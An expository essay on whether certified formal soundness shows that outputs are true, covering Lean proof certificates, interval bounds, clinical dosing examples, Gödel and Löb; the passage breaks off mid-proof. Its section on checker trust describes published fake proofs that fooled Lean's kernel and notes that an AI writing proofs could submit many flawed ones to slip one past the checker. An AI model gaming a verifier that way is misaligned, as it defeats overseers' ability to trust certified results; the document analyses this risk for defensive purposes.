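# Does certified formal soundness show that a system's outputs are true?

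## What soundness, certificates and truth mean

In formal certification, a computer's output comes with an object that another program can check, such as a mathematical proof or upper and lower bounds on some quantity. If the check succeeds, the output follows by permitted steps from stated premises. Mathematicians use such checks to confirm theorems, engineers use them to rule out whole classes of software faults, and some researchers want AI systems to pass them before stating anything as settled. Whether an output that passes is also true is a separate question, which is difficult partly because people in different fields use the word "sound" for different things.

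Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, argues that on high-stakes matters such as law, health or politics, an AI system should assert or deny a claim only when it can show a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined". Yet he warns, "A regime can be fully sound in its own terms while remaining epistemically misaligned". A regime is the declared formal setting of a certificate, meaning its language, rules, assumptions and checking procedure. It is misaligned when it doesn't fit the standards that a field applies to evidence, measurement and harm. He adds that nobody should mistake a certificate for a guarantee of substantive truth.

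### Three uses of "sound"

Philosophers apply the word to single arguments. In the definitions of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The encyclopedia's example of the gap between the two goes roughly like this:

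> All toasters are gold, and everything gold is a time machine.
> So all toasters are time machines.

The reasoning is faultless. If toasters were gold and gold things were time machines, toasters would be time machines. Both premises are false, though, so the argument is valid without being sound, and its conclusion is false as well. A sound argument cannot go wrong in this way, because true premises are part of the definition. (The failure of an argument doesn't refute its conclusion either: people reach true conclusions from false premises, or by bad reasoning, all the time.)

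Logicians apply "sound" to a whole proof system, that is, a set of rules for deriving sentences from other sentences, and in their usage the requirement of true premises drops out. Bordg (2026), in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, states the property for a logic in which he encodes geometry:

$$\mathbb{T} \vdash \sigma \implies (M \models \mathbb{T} \implies M \models \sigma)$$

Here $\mathbb{T}$ is a theory, meaning a set of premises or axioms, and $\sigma$ is a statement. The notation $\mathbb{T} \vdash \sigma$ means that the rules derive $\sigma$ from $\mathbb{T}$. $M$ is a structure, a collection of objects together with an interpretation of the theory's symbols, and $\models$ means "makes true". In words, whatever the rules derive from a theory holds in every structure where the theory holds. The usual proof of such a result is by induction on the length of the derivation. The axioms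 hold in $M$ by assumption, and the logician checks that no rule leads from statements true in $M$ to one false in $M$, so the last line of any derivation is also true in $M$.

Bordg reports a machine-checked proof that his logic is sound. He contrasts it with AlphaGeometry, an AI system that solves olympiad geometry problems, whose deduction engine has no such proof; in the first version, its designers wrote in 75 geometric rules by hand and the system took them as given. That makes a real difference to how far one can trust a derivation. But Bordg also points out that the guarantee belongs to the logic, so it extends automatically to any theory formulated in it. That includes the toaster theory, from whose two premises a sound proof system will derive that toasters are time machines. The derivation doesn't breach soundness, because the conclusion holds in every structure where the premises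 hold, but the actual world is not one of those structures. UT Austin's *Getting at Truth*, part of an online logic text, makes the same point with a unicorn. Its vocabulary also shows how easy it is to confuse the usages, because it calls an argument valid when a *sound* rule justifies every step, even though the conclusion may be false.

Computer scientists apply the word "sound" to programs that examine other programs. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on automated verification, takes a system $S$, an environment $E$ and a property $\Phi$, and calls a verifier sound if it outputs "YES" only if $S \| E \models \Phi$, meaning that the system running in that environment has the property. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a sound verifier as one that never misses a violation but may raise false alarms. "Casting out nines" is an unsound check. Monniaux (2022) recalls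 in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* that schoolchildren used it to test their multiplication by comparing remainders after division by nine. The correct product of 12 and 13 is 156, which leaves remainder 3, as it should. A child who swaps two digits and writes 165 also gets remainder 3, so the wrong answer passes.

The $S$ and $E$ in the definition of a sound verifier are mathematical descriptions, and the verifier has no access to the machine itself. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* explains that a proof about a program has to start from a mathematical definition of the program's behaviour, which may leave out things the concrete system does. The same paper describes sound techniques as those that produce only correct results, so if the analyser reports that a conversion cannot overflow, no overflow should be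 possible whatever the inputs and rounding errors. That description could be read as a guarantee about the hardware. It is safer to use "sound" in the narrower sense, in which a verifier with a poor model of the hardware can still be sound relative to that model, because this separates errors in reasoning from errors in description.

Only the philosopher's definition of a "sound argument" requires truth about the world. Someone who hears that an AI system's outputs are formally sound, and takes "sound" in this sense, assumes the system's premises are true, though perhaps nobody has examined them.

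### Certificates, checkers and regimes

A certificate is an object that a program, called the checker, can inspect to confirm that a formal statement holds under a regime. Jülich describes a regime inside an AI system as consisting of a format for certificates, rules for building them piece by piece, and a deterministic procedure for checking them. Two quite different kinds of regime fit this description.

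Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a person or an AI system writes definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a machine to verify them. For example, the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even relies on the definition that $n$ is even if there is some $k$ with $n = k + k$. The proof takes $a = j + j$ and $b = k + k$ and gives the number $j + k$, which works because $a + b = (j + k) + (j + k)$. Lean stores the finished proof as a data structure called the proof object. A comparatively small program, the kernel, accepts this object only if every step follows, by the rules of Lean's logic, from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. The proof object is the certificate and the kernel is the checker. The kernel applies the same rules regardless of who or what wrote the proof. Jülich gives the example of Lean Copilot, a tool in which a language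 model proposes proof steps and only the steps that the checker accepts count.

Suppose a neural network gives every loan application $x$ a score $s(x)$, and the lender approves applications that score at least 0.7. One run of the network yields a single score, say 0.74. But the input data may be slightly off, and the computer rounds at many steps, so the lender may want to know the range of possible scores. Interval bound propagation, one of the techniques Jülich cites, starts with a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, ranges that must contain every possible intermediate value. If some quantity inside the network is $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.5 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.3 and 0.4, its lowest possible value is $2(0.5) - 0.4 = 0.6$ and its highest is $2(0.6) - 0.3 = 0.9$. Continuing through the last layer gives a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ on the score, and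 a checker can verify the computation.

Jülich's rule for using such a bound against a threshold $\tau$ is short:

- if $\ell \geq \tau$, the certificate licenses the assertion that the score reaches the threshold;
- if $u < \tau$, it licenses the denial;
- in every other case the system returns "Undetermined".

The loan system may assert that the score is at least 0.7 if the certified bounds are 0.71 and 0.78. It may not assert this if the bounds are 0.68 and 0.79, even though the computed score of 0.74 is above 0.7. The bounds hold only for the input variation, numerical precision and rounding that the regime declares. Jülich observes that the low-precision arithmetic in common use can shift scores and even change which option scores highest, so a bound on an idealised network that uses exact real numbers would not automatically cover the deployed one.

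In either case, the checker confirms a formal statement, about Lean's natural numbers or about a number that a network computes. The user of the loan system presumably cares about a different claim, the world-claim that the applicant will repay. Jülich gives the two kinds of claim separate symbols, $\psi$ for claims about the system's own computations and $\varphi$ for claims about the world. He says that his three verdicts record what a system is entitled to say and are not truth values. A certificate that $s(x) \geq 0.7$ proves that inequality, but it doesn't show whether the applicant will repay.

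### Truth in a structure and truth about the world

The sign $\models$ in the definitions above stands for a precise notion of truth that descends from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions*, Tarski set out in 1933 to define "true sentence" for formal languages whose sentences already had meanings. He required a definition to yield an equivalence for each sentence, such as "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To handle words like "all", he used a more general relation, satisfaction, between a formula and an assignment of objects to its variables. An assignment satisfies "F and G" if it satisfies both F and G. It satisfies "for all $x$, G" if G remains satisfied whichever object one assigns to $x$. A sentence with no free variables is true if every assignment satisfies it.

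Modern logicians mostly use a later version, which Tarski published with Robert Vaught in 1956. In this version, symbols such as $<$ or $+$ have no fixed meaning until a structure supplies one. For example, the sentence "for every $x$ there is a $y$ with $x < y$" is true in the natural numbers with their usual order but false in the structure that contains only 1, 2 and 3. We can therefore only ask whether the sentence is true in a particular structure.

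Raatikainen (2006), in *Truth, Correspondence, Models, and Tarski*, stresses how far this is from Tarski's 1933 project. In model theory, the branch of logic that studies structures, the language stays the same while its interpretation varies. For the early Tarski, a new interpretation made a new language, and he thought it meaningless to ask whether signs without a meaning are true. His terminology reflected the difference. In 1933, when he considered one formal language over various restricted domains, he called its sentences "correct in the domain" and kept "true" for the domain of all individuals.

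Philosophers dispute whether Tarski's definition amounts to a correspondence theory, on which a true sentence is one that fits the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* gives this as the prevailing reading. Raatikainen contrasts Karl Popper, who credited Tarski with rehabilitating the correspondence theory, with Susan Haack, who denied that Tarski had offered one. Judging certificates probably doesn't require settling the dispute. The world-claim about the loan applicant requires only that truth depends on how things are in the world, a weak idea that Raatikainen distinguishes from more ambitious ones. Those who identify truth with proof would resist even this idea, at least within mathematics.

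Suppose we read the symbols of a theory as standing for real things, such as applicants and repayments. If the world under that reading satisfies every premise, it is one of the structures $M$ in the definition, and soundness guarantees that the conclusion is also true. If any premise fails, the definition places no constraint on the conclusion. Inspecting the derivation cannot show whether a premise about applicants and repayments holds, so the step from certificate to truth needs conditions that lie outside the proof.

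### Completeness and consistency

Completeness is the converse of soundness. Monniaux calls a proof system complete, for a given meaning of its sentences, if it can prove everything that is true under that meaning. His example is first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", which can prove any property that is true in all models, by Gödel's completeness theorem. A verifier that answered "NO" to every question would be sound but useless, since it would never wrongly answer "YES".

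Practical verifiers are usually incomplete, sometimes in odd ways. Monniaux describes a small program whose counter starts at 0 and never exceeds 42. A textbook interval analysis computes the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, extrapolates to "anything from 0 upwards", and then fails to prove that the counter stays below 1,000. The same analysis succeeds if it starts from the vaguer information that the counter is between 0 and 42. Some incompleteness is unavoidable. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* notes that no method of program verification can at once be sound, fully automatic, complete and certain to finish, unless the program's memory is assumed to be finite.

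Jülich does not require his checkers to be complete and accepts that they may fail to certify a true claim, so a missing certificate is at best weak evidence that the claim is false. A counterexample, however, disproves a property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) considers the function $f(x) = x$ and the property that inputs within 0.1 of 1 always give outputs of at least 1. The input 0.99 disproves this property because its output is also 0.99. The book explains that when the logic can encode all the functions involved, a failed property always comes with such a counterexample.

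A theory is consistent if the rules never derive both a statement and its negation from it, whether or not the theory is true. Any theory that holds in at least one structure is consistent under sound rules, because no structure makes both a statement and its negation true. But that structure need not resemble the world. The toaster premises are consistent because they hold in an imaginary structure where gold toasters travel through time. They also hold trivially in a structure with neither toasters nor gold. An inconsistent theory is much worse, since in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, and a checker would accept a proof of anything. The proof system would still be sound, because soundness only requires a conclusion to hold in every structure that satisfies the premises, and no structure satisfies inconsistent premises.

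## What a valid certificate proves

Suppose a hospital has a system that certifies doses of a drug which leaves the body through the kidneys. The drug builds up in patients whose kidneys work poorly, so the system certifies the standard dose only if the patient's creatinine clearance is at least 30 mL/min. Creatinine is a waste product that the muscles release into the blood, and its clearance is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of it each minute. The system estimates the clearance from a blood test with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man is

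$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg}}{72 \times \text{serum creatinine in mg/dL}}$$

One patient is an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and has a serum creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL. The formula gives $(140-80) \times 60 / (72 \times 0.8) = 62.5$ mL/min, more than double the threshold. The system certifies the dose, and a checker that repeats the calculation accepts the certificate.

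The checker has confirmed the formal statement that the formula returns at least 30 for the values entered. It has not confirmed that this man's kidneys clear at least 30 mL/min, which is what the doctor wants to know.

### The conditional guarantee

Soundness in the logician's sense guarantees that the formal statement is true in the intended structure if the premises are true there and the rules preserve truth. The intended structure is what the symbols are supposed to describe, in this case the hospital's patients and their kidneys.

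Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, prove a guarantee of this kind for systems that look up facts and hand them to a language model. Their system starts from a set $E$ of base facts, which come from sources, and a finite set $\mathcal{T}$ of rules. Each rule has the form "whenever these relations hold, that one holds as well", without any negation. For example:

- If a patient takes a medicine, and the medicine contains a substance, then the patient is exposed to the substance.
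- If a patient is exposed to a substance, and the substance interacts with a drug, then the patient should avoid the drug.

Suppose the base facts are that the patient takes medicine A, that A contains substance B, and that B interacts with drug C. One round of the rules adds that the patient is exposed to B. A second adds that the patient should avoid C. A third adds nothing, so the process stops. It always stops eventually, because finitely many people, substances and relations allow only finitely many facts. Wang and Wu write $\mathrm{Cl}_{\mathcal{T}}(E)$ for the final set, the closure of $E$ under the rules.

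Let $M$ be the intended structure and $\mathrm{At}(M)$ the set of simple facts that are true in it. The theorem needs two assumptions. Source correctness is the assumption that every base fact is true, $E \subseteq \mathrm{At}(M)$. Rule soundness is the assumption that every rule in $\mathcal{T}$ is valid in $M$. The conclusion is

$$\mathrm{Cl}_{\mathcal{T}}(E) \subseteq \mathrm{At}(M),$$

or in words, everything that the system derives is true in the intended structure.

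The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. After zero rounds the system has only the base facts, which are true by source correctness. Suppose that all the facts are true after $n$ rounds. Any new fact in round $n+1$ comes from applying one rule to premises that were already there after round $n$. Those premises are true, so by rule soundness the new fact is true as well. Since the process stops after finitely many rounds, the whole closure is true.

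If an assumption fails, the proof breaks, but a checker will still accept the derivation. Suppose the manufacturer has changed the recipe and A no longer contains B. The first step of the induction then fails, but the system will still derive that the patient is exposed to B. Or suppose A is an ointment that never reaches the bloodstream. Then the first rule is not valid, so the later step fails.

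Wang and Wu call their theorem "conditional, as it must be", since mathematics cannot show that a source is right merely because a system has taken it in. They use "ground truth" to mean certified relative to an evidence protocol and a set of rules, not metaphysical truth. The theorem does rule out the inference engine adding conclusions of its own. They reinforce this with a design rule that no similarity score, neural prediction or assertion by a language model can turn a hypothesis into a certified fact. That seems well worth having in a system built around a language model, but it doesn't make the base facts any more reliable.

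In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose facts and rules from a text, which a solver uses only after a gate has checked them against the source. Their soundness theorem assumes that both the source checker and the verifier of derivations are sound. They have not shown that source checkers are sound when they read ordinary language. In their tests with medical calculators, the gate checks types and units and whether two readings of the patient's record agree, and they acknowledge that a misread value can still pass. The dosing system might pick up the 0.8 mg/dL from an old report when the current value is 1.8. Both values are plausible and in the right unit, but 1.8 gives a clearance of only 27.8 mL/min.

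Rereading the text helps catch random slips, but it helps much less with a mistake the model makes every time. On a set of questions about contracts, two readings by the model DeepSeek sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues added a recheck against the source, which removed a quarter of these wrong answers but also led to more answers being withheld.

### From the formal statement to a true world-claim

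To conclude that the patient's clearance really is at least 30 mL/min, the doctor needs four things besides the checker's acceptance:

- The checker works, so that its acceptance means the formula does return at least 30.
- The formal statement is faithful. It has the threshold, the units and the direction of the inequality that the doctor has in mind.
- The premises are true. The man is 80, weighs 60 kg and has 0.8 mg/dL of creatinine in his blood.
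- The model fits. For this man, the formula's result is close enough to what his kidneys do.

A better reasoning engine reduces errors in reasoning, but it doesn't correct the inputs it reasons from. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) give an example from Sudoku in *Position*. SATNet, a network that learns the rules of the puzzle from examples, solved 98.3% of test puzzles similar to those it had trained on but only 3.2% of puzzles that started with fewer digits. NeurASP uses a network only to read the printed digits and a symbolic solver to fill in the rest. Its grids obeyed the rules 100% of the time, given the digits as read. This is a large gain, but as Kong and colleagues point out, the failures move from reasoning to perception. If the network reads a 1 as a 7 and the puzzle still has a solution, the solver returns a valid grid for a different puzzle from the one printed.

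We can put rough numbers on the four conditions. The following are invented. Suppose that among the outputs a system certifies, the chance that the checker accepted wrongly is 0.000001, the chance that the formal statement is unfaithful is 0.05, the chance that some premise is false is 0.03, and the chance that the model doesn't fit is 0.02. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If nothing goes wrong, the output is true. Hence

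$$P(\text{true}) \geq 1 - (0.000001 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.899999,$$

or about 0.90. This holds however the failures depend on one another. (If they are independent, the chance that all four conditions hold is slightly higher, about 0.903.) A checker a thousand times as reliable would raise the bound to 0.899999999. Halving the chance of an unfaithful statement would raise it to about 0.925. Someone who wants more true outputs from this system should leave the checker alone and look at the translation.

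The figure of 0.90 is only a lower bound because an output can be true even when a condition fails. If the man's creatinine is really 1.2 mg/dL, a premise is false and the guarantee no longer applies, but the formula then gives 41.7 mL/min, which is still above 30. The conclusion holds for any value up to about 1.67, so it could still be true if the entry were wrong by a factor of two. Finding a flaw in a certificate is therefore a reason to stop relying on it and look for other evidence.

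Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, uses a similar idea to estimate how often software will fail. Software without faults never fails, so the probability of failure is the probability that the software has faults multiplied by the probability that it fails if it has them. In the dosing case, if some condition fails for at most 10% of outputs, and 30% of those outputs are false, then at most 3% of all outputs are false. But we rarely know what share of those outputs is false, so the cautious bound of 0.90 is often the best available.

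### Where the proof stops

Jülich distinguishes three levels of claim. In the dosing case, the model-claim, which is about the system's own computation, is that the formula returns at least 30. The world-claim is that the man's clearance is at least 30 mL/min. Between them is the warrant-claim, that the system is entitled to assert the world-claim under a declared standard of evidence and threshold, given the public record at a certain time. The hospital might declare, for example, that only a blood test from its own laboratory within the last 48 hours counts as evidence.

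Jülich's three verdicts apply to the warrant-claim, so "Asserted" means that the system has met the hospital's conditions for saying that the clearance is high enough. The man's kidneys could still be failing. When a model produces the verdict, according to Jülich, the internal certificate is typically necessary for a warrant but never sufficient. The evidence must also have a known origin, the case must fall within the declared scope, and people must have a way to challenge the result. A warrant can also exist without a numerical certificate, as when a clerk confirms an entry in an official register.

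The warrant depends on the record at a given time, so it can lapse even if the software stays the same. If the system certifies a dose at nine o'clock and a new blood test arrives at noon, the calculation is still correct for the numbers it used, but it no longer supports giving the dose. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, build a formal theory of this problem. In their example, an AI agent helping a woman named Oma renew her passport checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record may still be true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. Their rules therefore require current evidence and authority, as well as a justified claim, before the agent acts. Part of their theory is encoded in Lean, but the application's developers still have to supply the domain knowledge, the interpretation of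 messages and the policy.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes semantic from computational verification. Semantic verification would establish that an output is correct about external reality, for example that a diagnosis is right. He doesn't attempt it, because it would require formalising the world. Computational verification establishes that an output meets a stated specification, given the inputs. In his example, a clinical tool splits a recommendation into small claims and reports 95% support for them. One claim is that a creatinine clearance of 22 mL/min is within the permitted range for a drug, but the drug's official label, which the tool itself retrieved, contradicts it. A proof that the support score is exactly 95% would be valid computational verification, but the recommendation would still be dangerous.

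In Koomullil's design, the language model sits below a "trust boundary". Its outputs go to Lean as inputs of declared types, and the structured computations above the boundary come with certificates. If a proof needs something that Lean cannot establish, the designer has to declare it as a named axiom. Koomullil sorts these axioms into four tiers. The first consists of three axioms of Lean itself. The second contains theorems of ordinary mathematics that nobody has yet added to Lean's library, and the third contains cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint. The second and third tiers could shrink as the libraries grow. The fourth contains five "oracles", which are assumptions that a learned model or a human expert has judged correctly. These will remain, because removing them would mean formalising what it is to understand a text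 correctly.

| Oracle | What it assumes | Evidence that Koomullil asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | One set of rewordings keeps the meaning of a text and another set changes it | Examples labelled for sameness of meaning |
| Signed support | A model correctly judges whether each passage supports, contradicts or leaves open each claim | Agreement with expert labels on texts from the field |
| Decomposition | The small claims into which a model splits an answer add up to the answer | How often the answer can be rebuilt from its parts |
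| Step confidence | The stated confidence in a reasoning step is no higher than the chance that the step is right | Agreement with people who grade the steps |
| Independent samples | Repeated answers are independent draws from the same distribution | Logs showing that the runs shared no state |

Koomullil holds that a deployment without such evidence for every oracle it uses is not auditable, even if Lean accepts all the proofs. This gives an auditor a short, definite list of questions, which is an improvement on a bare confidence score. But the list contains only the assumptions that somebody declared as axioms, and one of his own experiments exposed a gap outside it. He had Lean check the file operations that an AI agent proposed against written conditions for safe actions, with certificates that used no axioms. The check blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, compared with 28%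 for a simple list of forbidden patterns, but his target was 95%. The written conditions did not cover the remaining attacks, and an audit of axioms could not reveal this, because a condition that nobody thought of is not an axiom.

Rushby divides the doubts that remain about a safety argument into two kinds. Logic doubt is about whether the argument is valid, and formal verification can eliminate it if the methods and tools are sound. Epistemic doubt is about whether our knowledge of the world, as expressed in models and requirements, is accurate and complete. As an extreme example, he cites his own use of a proof assistant to verify Anselm's ontological argument for the existence of God. Most people would want to examine the argument's premises before accepting its conclusion.

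Rushby also cites evidence from aviation about which doubt matters more in practice. He said in 2013 that every aircraft incident due to software so far had been rooted in flawed requirements rather than in defects in implementing them. In 2005, an Airbus A340 from Hong Kong was nearing London when two engines flamed out and the crew found some tanks critically low on fuel. The aircraft had two fuel control computers, each with a backup, and was designed to give control to whichever seemed healthiest. Both reported faults. The one judged healthiest could not send its output, and the backups stayed off because the two computers had not both reported failure. Rushby classes this software as correct but imperfect, meaning that it did what its flawed specification required.

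Rushby cautions that other fields may differ from aviation. Aircraft makers also put enormous effort into checking code against requirements, so the surviving errors are likely to be elsewhere. But this selection effect should appear wherever formal checking works well, so the pattern probably carries over to certified AI outputs.

### How far to trust the checker

Designers of proof assistants try to keep the kernel small because it has to catch the mistakes of the much larger programs that search for proofs. A false theorem can get through only if part of the trusted base fails. The trusted base consists of the kernel and whatever the kernel and its user rely on, such as the compiler, the hardware and the display. Lean (2026) lists several kernels written independently by different people, including the reference kernel in C++, nanoda in Rust, and one in Lean. Having several is useful because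 a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

The outermost part of the trusted base is what the user sees. In versions of Lean up to 4.12.0, a missing error message could make Lean appear to have accepted a proof of "False", the statement from which everything follows. Morrison (2025) explained that this was a user interface bug, not a soundness bug. Lean had never added the supposed theorem to its store of results, and an attempt to use it in another proof failed. A grading program that looked only for error messages would still have passed the false proof.

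Another weakness is that a proof the kernel accepts can contain a hole. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and then treats the theorem as proved, though with a warning. To catch these holes, Koomullil counts a certificate as valid only if it also passes an axiom audit. A Lean command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems, and any `sorry` shows up as an extra axiom. A certificate passes if the list contains only axioms it declares and Lean's three standard ones, which say that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that related elements become equal in a quotient. Of the 46 declarations Koomullil audited in his own system, 17 depended on no axioms and 29 on standard or declared ones.

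Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the audit matters. The security company used a flaw in how Lean extracts parts of text strings to produce a tiny "proof" of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove. Lean's editor displayed the blue marks of a checked proof, so a casual user would have missed the fake. The flaw was not in the kernel. The proof relied on running compiled code, and a careful user would have caught this with an axiom audit, which lists the additional axiom that brings the compiler into the trusted base.

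In July 2026 the kernel itself failed twice within a week. Lean (2026) reported on 22 July that Patrick Hulin, with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, had found a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. This bug was fairly mild, because the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already do damage more directly. The bug also did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

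The second bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, knowing that the proof was fake. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda both accepted the proof, and that the axiom audit listed no axioms. The release note by Lean (2026) confirms that the bug could defeat even comparator. A forum user, skybrian, quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to that account, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the fake to a short proof of "False" on 28 July, and a fix followed one hour after his report.

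Nanoda also accepted Kumar's proof, although according to Lean, nanoda did not have the same bug. The proof exploited both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. If two checkers each let through one bad proof in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will let through the same bad proof only once in a million. Rushby warns against multiplying failure rates this way for backup systems in engineering, because a case that defeats one system is probably hard for the other. An attacker can also create this dependence deliberately, which makes joint failure even more likely.

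*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post on the Collatz affair, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so the Lean developers are not unusually careless. A kernel bug also doesn't mean that the theorems in Lean's library are false. They are uncertified for now, and Brossard advises organisations with security-critical proofs to run them again on the corrected kernel. We can't infer from these cases how often a kernel accepts a false theorem by accident, because people went looking for the bugs and built proofs to exploit them.

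They do cast doubt on the 0.000001 in the error budget if an AI system writes the proofs and gains from having them accepted. If each flawed proof has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past the checker, a program that submits a million different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of such exploits, "This is going to keep happening". Human judgement provides some protection for now. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including the AI model Claude, could find the cheat. Its author is betting that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny, and someone has taken the other side. One possible remedy is Candle, a checker that Kumar helped to write and that has its own proof of correctness. Such a proof would rule out many bugs in the checker's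 code, but it would rely on a description of the machine that runs the checker.

### Proofs about real numbers and machines that round

The description of the machine matters in practice for neural networks, because a property proved for exact real numbers can fail completely when the computer rounds its calculations.

Half precision is a 16-bit number format common in AI systems. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a network takes an input $x$, adds 2,048, and subtracts 2,048 in a later layer. In real arithmetic the output is $x$, so a verifier can prove that every input from 0.9 to 1 gives an output of at least 0.9. In half precision, 2,048 plus 0.95 rounds to 2,048, and the subtraction leaves 0. Every other input in the range also gives 0, so the proved property fails for all of them. The property holds if the machine does the subtraction first, so it can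 depend on the order of operations. Using 32-bit single precision only moves the problem to numbers above about 16.8 million.

The verifier is still sound relative to its description of the machine, but the description is wrong. Jülich requires bounds that cover the deployed system. One can get them by widening each stored number $c$ into a range from $c - \delta$ to $c + \delta$, where $\delta$ covers the possible rounding error. The system then abstains more often. If rounding adds 0.02 on either side of a loan score between 0.71 and 0.78, the range becomes 0.69 to 0.80, and a system with a threshold of 0.7 has to return "Undetermined".

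In deep networks the ranges tend to grow from layer to layer. Jülich concedes that for the largest language models strict interval bounds become too wide to be useful, and he allows substitutes such as conformal prediction and randomised smoothing. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a set of answers containing the right one with a stated frequency, as long as new cases are like the ones used to calibrate it. Randomised smoothing gives guarantees that hold with high probability. Both methods are useful, but their guarantees are weaker than strict bounds, and their assumptions and failure rates must be included in the error budget.

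The dosing formula is so short that machine rounding hardly matters, but the laboratory's rounding does. A creatinine value of 0.8 mg/dL, reported to one decimal place, could be anything from 0.75 to 0.85, which puts the man's estimated clearance between 58.8 and 66.7 mL/min, well above the threshold. For a man of the same age and weight with a reported value of 1.7, a system that used only the reported value would calculate a clearance of 29.4 and deny the dose. The possible range is 28.6 to 30.3, which spans the threshold, so under Jülich's rule the system has to answer "Undetermined".

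## Whether proof ever amounts to truth

Proof is most likely to amount to truth in pure mathematics, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't depend on measurements, such as blood test results, or on how they are rounded. If the checker works and the formal statement accurately expresses the intended theorem, the only remaining question is whether the axioms are true.

Much of the discussion concerns Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms, which hardly anyone doubts, state basic facts about adding one, addition and multiplication, such as $x + 0 = x$. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and $n+1$ has it whenever $n$ does, then every number has it.

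### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic has a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved in it.

Gödel's own example is artificial, but there are more natural ones. Writing 4 as $2^2$, replacing each 2 with a 3, and subtracting 1 gives $3^3 - 1 = 26$. Writing 26 in powers of 3, as $2 \cdot 3^2 + 2 \cdot 3 + 2$, replacing each 3 with a 4, and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next numbers are 60 and 83, and the sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence of this kind eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove this, so a checker for PA will never accept a certificate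 for Goodstein's theorem. Goodstein's own proof used methods stronger than PA. According to the encyclopedia, Gödel's result concerns derivability in a particular system, not provability in any absolute sense.

Logicians can assign a code number to every formula and every proof, so the language of arithmetic can express "some number codes a proof of $A$", usually abbreviated $\Box A$. A theory can therefore contain statements about what it proves. If $\bot$ is a falsehood such as $0 = 1$, then $\neg\Box\bot$ expresses that the theory is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent theory at least as strong as PA proves its own $\neg\Box\bot$.

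A theory's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, as the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out. Any reassurance has to come from outside the theory. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a form of induction along an ordering that extends beyond the natural numbers. Even many people who distrust set theory find that principle acceptable, but anyone who relies on Gentzen's proof has to trust a principle that PA cannot prove.

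### Löb's theorem

Consistency only rules out contradictions, but someone who relies on certificates wants to know that whatever the regime proves is true. In the notation above, this is $\Box A \to A$ for every sentence $A$. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent theory like PA can prove $\Box A \to A$ only when it already proves $A$.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox, an argument that seems to prove any claim, such as that the moon is made of cheese. Let $C$ be the sentence "If $C$ is true, the moon is made of cheese." Suppose $C$ is true. Its condition is then met, so the moon is made of cheese. This shows that if $C$ is true, the moon is made of cheese. That conditional is $C$ itself, so $C$ is true, and the moon is made of cheese. Löb's proof has the same form, with "provable" in place of "true".

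It needs three facts about provability in a theory $T$:

- (P1) If $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves $\Box A$.
- (P2) $T$ proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$.
- (P3) $T$ proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$.

Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box A \to A$. A general result called the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence $S$ for which $T$ proves $S \leftrightarrow (\Box S \to A)$. Then $T$ proves each of the following:

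1. $S \to (\Box S \to A)$, from the choice of $S$.
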